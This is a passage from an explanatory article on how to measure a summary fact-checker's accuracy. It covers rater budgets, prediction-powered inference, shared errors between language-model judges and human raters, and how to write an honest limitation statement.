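| Offensive text | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, spreading the ratings over as many items as possible usually worked best. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with one rater for each of 2,500 items, but only 56% of the time with 25 raters for each of 100 items. The task with 12 categories was an exception, perhaps because a single rating is a poor guide to the most common answer when there are many options.

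In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google Research article summarising the work, Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. But they also write that adding items helps more than adding raters when the goal is to match the majority. The advice to use more than ten raters applies to a developer who wants to know how opinions are divided, for example on whether a summary's tone is fair. The summary checker gives yes-or-no verdicts, and its developer mostly wants accuracy, so more sentences are a better use of the budget than more raters.

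Two other papers support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well some of a panel's votes predict the rest. In three datasets, a second additional vote on an item improved the predictions only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 budget settings, spreading votes over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer, and significantly better in 14.

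However, having one rater per item is different from having one rater for the whole test. The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* drew each item's ratings independently, so one person's strictness could not affect every label. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments. For toxic comments, the budget needed to compare accuracies rose from 500 ratings to 2,500, although one rater per item was still best. For chatbot safety, the comparison needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation.

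For the 300 sentences in the rare-error example, a sensible compromise is for the developer and a colleague to label 180 each, with 60 in common. They can measure their agreement on those 60. The other 240 are split between them at random, so they can also check whether one of them finds errors more often. This takes 360 labels, compared with 600 if both labelled every sentence.

### Combining human and automatic labels

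A language model could label all 10,000 sentences at little cost, but its labels may be biased. Prediction-powered inference combines such automatic labels with a small number of human ones:

estimate = human average + λ × (automatic average on all items − automatic average on the items people labelled)

The number λ sets how much weight the automatic labels get. If people label a random sample, both automatic averages estimate the same quantity, so the difference in brackets is zero on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the automatic labels are biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. The difference corrects for luck in the sample. If the language model's labels suggest that the sampled items are harder than the rest, the human average is probably a little too low, and the formula raises it.

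Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians have long used formulas equivalent to this method's to combine a small survey with information available for everyone.

Suppose the company also wants to know how often its router picks the right model for a request. A person judges 200 of the router's choices, drawn at random, and a language model judges the same 200 (the numbers are invented):

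| | Language model: right choice | Language model: wrong choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: right choice | 170 | 6 | 176 |
| Person: wrong choice | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

The router's accuracy on this sample is 88% according to the person's labels and 92% according to the language model's labels. On all 10,000 requests, it is 93% according to the language model's labels. The best λ here is about 0.54, so the combined estimate is 88% + 0.54 × (93% − 92%), or about 88.5%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 250 human labels alone.

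The language model saves only 50 labels, even though its labels matched the person's 90% of the time. Both usually marked the router as right, so much of that agreement is uninformative. The saving depends on the correlation between their labels, ρ, which is only 0.46 here. With the best λ and plenty of automatic labels, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction ρ², or 21%.

Published results also show useful but modest gains. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), adding judgments by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human annotations of search results lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as 18 more human annotations would have. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbots' answers 68% of the time. If each answer won about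 half the time, the correlation between GPT-5.2's preferences and people's would be 0.37, and the variance would fall by only 13%.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judging model is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

With very few human labels, the method can do worse than using the human labels alone, because the developer has to estimate λ from the same small sample. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for normally distributed data, the correlation between human and automatic labels must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the method to help, where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. They also warn that using the same labels to choose λ and calculate the interval tends to make the interval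 too narrow. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this method with an older one, which estimates how often the language model mislabels right and wrong cases and uses those error rates to correct its overall result. The older method gives 91% for the router, but the language model recognised only 10 of the 24 choices that the person called wrong. The estimate would have been 88% if it had recognised 8, and 92% if it had recognised 12. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), this kind of correction can be more precise than human labels alone, but only for some combinations of error rates and true accuracy.

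None of these methods corrects mistakes in the human labels, including any that the person shares with the router.

### A language model as second rater

A developer without a willing colleague may want to use a language model as the second rater. The model would need to label about as well as a person and make different mistakes from the component. Recent research suggests that many models can do the first on some tasks, but that the second is much harder.

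*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, but the test required the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. It repeatedly takes three people's labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes. The model passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

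The researchers tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) when the researchers counted each model's best prompting method. Every model passed on one dataset and none passed on four others, so a developer can't assume that a model that labels restaurant reviews well will also label summaries well.

The test needs about 100 items with at least three human labels each. A developer who can collect that many labels no longer needs a model as second rater for a small test set, though a model could still save work on a large one. The test also can't detect mistakes that the people and the model share, or show whether the model makes the same mistakes as the component.

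In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Although the language models reason before answering, they gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time when Jev was most confident and wrong according to human labels. The figure would have been 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated these errors. Some of the human labels may be wrong, which would make the models appear to share more errors than they do, but a developer who used these models to check Jev would have found very few of its confident mistakes.

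Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked wrong answers correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

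Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *m* and *n*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is:

*mn* + ρ√(*m*(1 − *m*) *n*(1 − *n*))

In their tests of activation classifiers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But with one type of classifier the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Applied to the summary checker, which misses about 35% of unsupported sentences, the formula gives:

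| Second model's miss rate | Correlation | Unsupported sentences both miss | Share of the checker's misses that the second model catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 7.0% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 13.9% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 12.0% | 66% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 8.7% | 75% |

In this example, halving the second model's miss rate helps more than choosing a model from another family. The developer can estimate the overlap from items a person has labelled. In the router example, the language model approved 14 of the 24 choices the person called wrong, so it would be a poor second rater there.

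The developer can also find some shared errors without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and the opposite claim. If two models accept both statements, they share at least one error. The developer could do this with "The museum opened on schedule" and "The museum opened a year late", since the source can't support both. But the check misses every case where both models reject the true statement and accept the false one.

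A language model is therefore most useful for finding sentences that a person should recheck. If its label differs from the checker's or the developer's, one of the labels is wrong or the sentence is debatable. The developer learns much less when the labels match, especially if the language model comes from the same company or has the same instructions as the model inside the checker.

### When natural samples are not enough

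Contracts may prevent the company from sampling sentences from customers' summaries by forbidding it to keep customers' documents or show them to raters. If it can use only documents from customers who gave permission, or only summaries that customers complained about, the sample represents only those groups. The company could instead run the summariser on public documents of similar kinds. The output and its errors would be real, but the developer would have to guess the right mix of documents.

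A natural sample also goes out of date. Suppose an improved summariser produces half as many unsupported sentences, while the checker's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. In 10,000 sentences, the checker will now flag about 90 errors instead of 180, but still raise about 120 false alarms, so its precision falls from 60% to 43%. Its recall may change too if the remaining errors are of different kinds. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of "future-proofing" for language models trained to judge other models' answers. The developer should label a new sample after each major change to the summariser and can keep the written items as a quick test that the checker still catches familiar errors.

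Some harmful errors are so rare that they are unlikely to appear in any random sample the developer can afford to label, so the developer has to write test cases for them. Suppose one sentence in 100,000 drops the word "not" from a medical warning. A random sample of 300 sentences has a 0.3% chance of including such an error, and raters would need to label about 300,000 sentences to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

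### A limitation statement for the checker

Colleagues who see only "95% accurate" will probably assume that it applies to customers' summaries, so the developer should publish a short statement with the score. If the 60 written items are the only test, it should say plainly that nobody has measured the checker's accuracy for customers. If the company has also carried out the rare-error study, the statement could read:

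> This checker flags sentences in a summary that the source document may not support. Its developer wrote and labelled 60 test sentences and used them to improve the checker, so its current score of 57 out of 60 does not estimate its accuracy on customers' summaries. We then froze the checker and labelled random samples from 10,000 sentences in customers' summaries. Two employees, one of whom built the checker, labelled the sentences without seeing its verdicts. Neither is a customer, and they disagreed on 6 of the 60 sentences that both of them labelled. About 60% of the checker's flags were correct (95% interval 50% to 70%). We estimate that it catches 65% of unsupported sentences, but this figure depends on only two missed errors. The true figure could easily be as low as 34% or as high as 94%, and mistakes in our labels add further uncertainty. These results apply to the current summariser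 and the customers it had when we drew the samples. They do not show how well the checker catches rare but serious errors, such as a missing "not" in a medical warning. Editors can use the flags to decide what to read first, but the results do not justify deleting flagged sentences automatically or assuming that a sentence is correct because the checker passed it.
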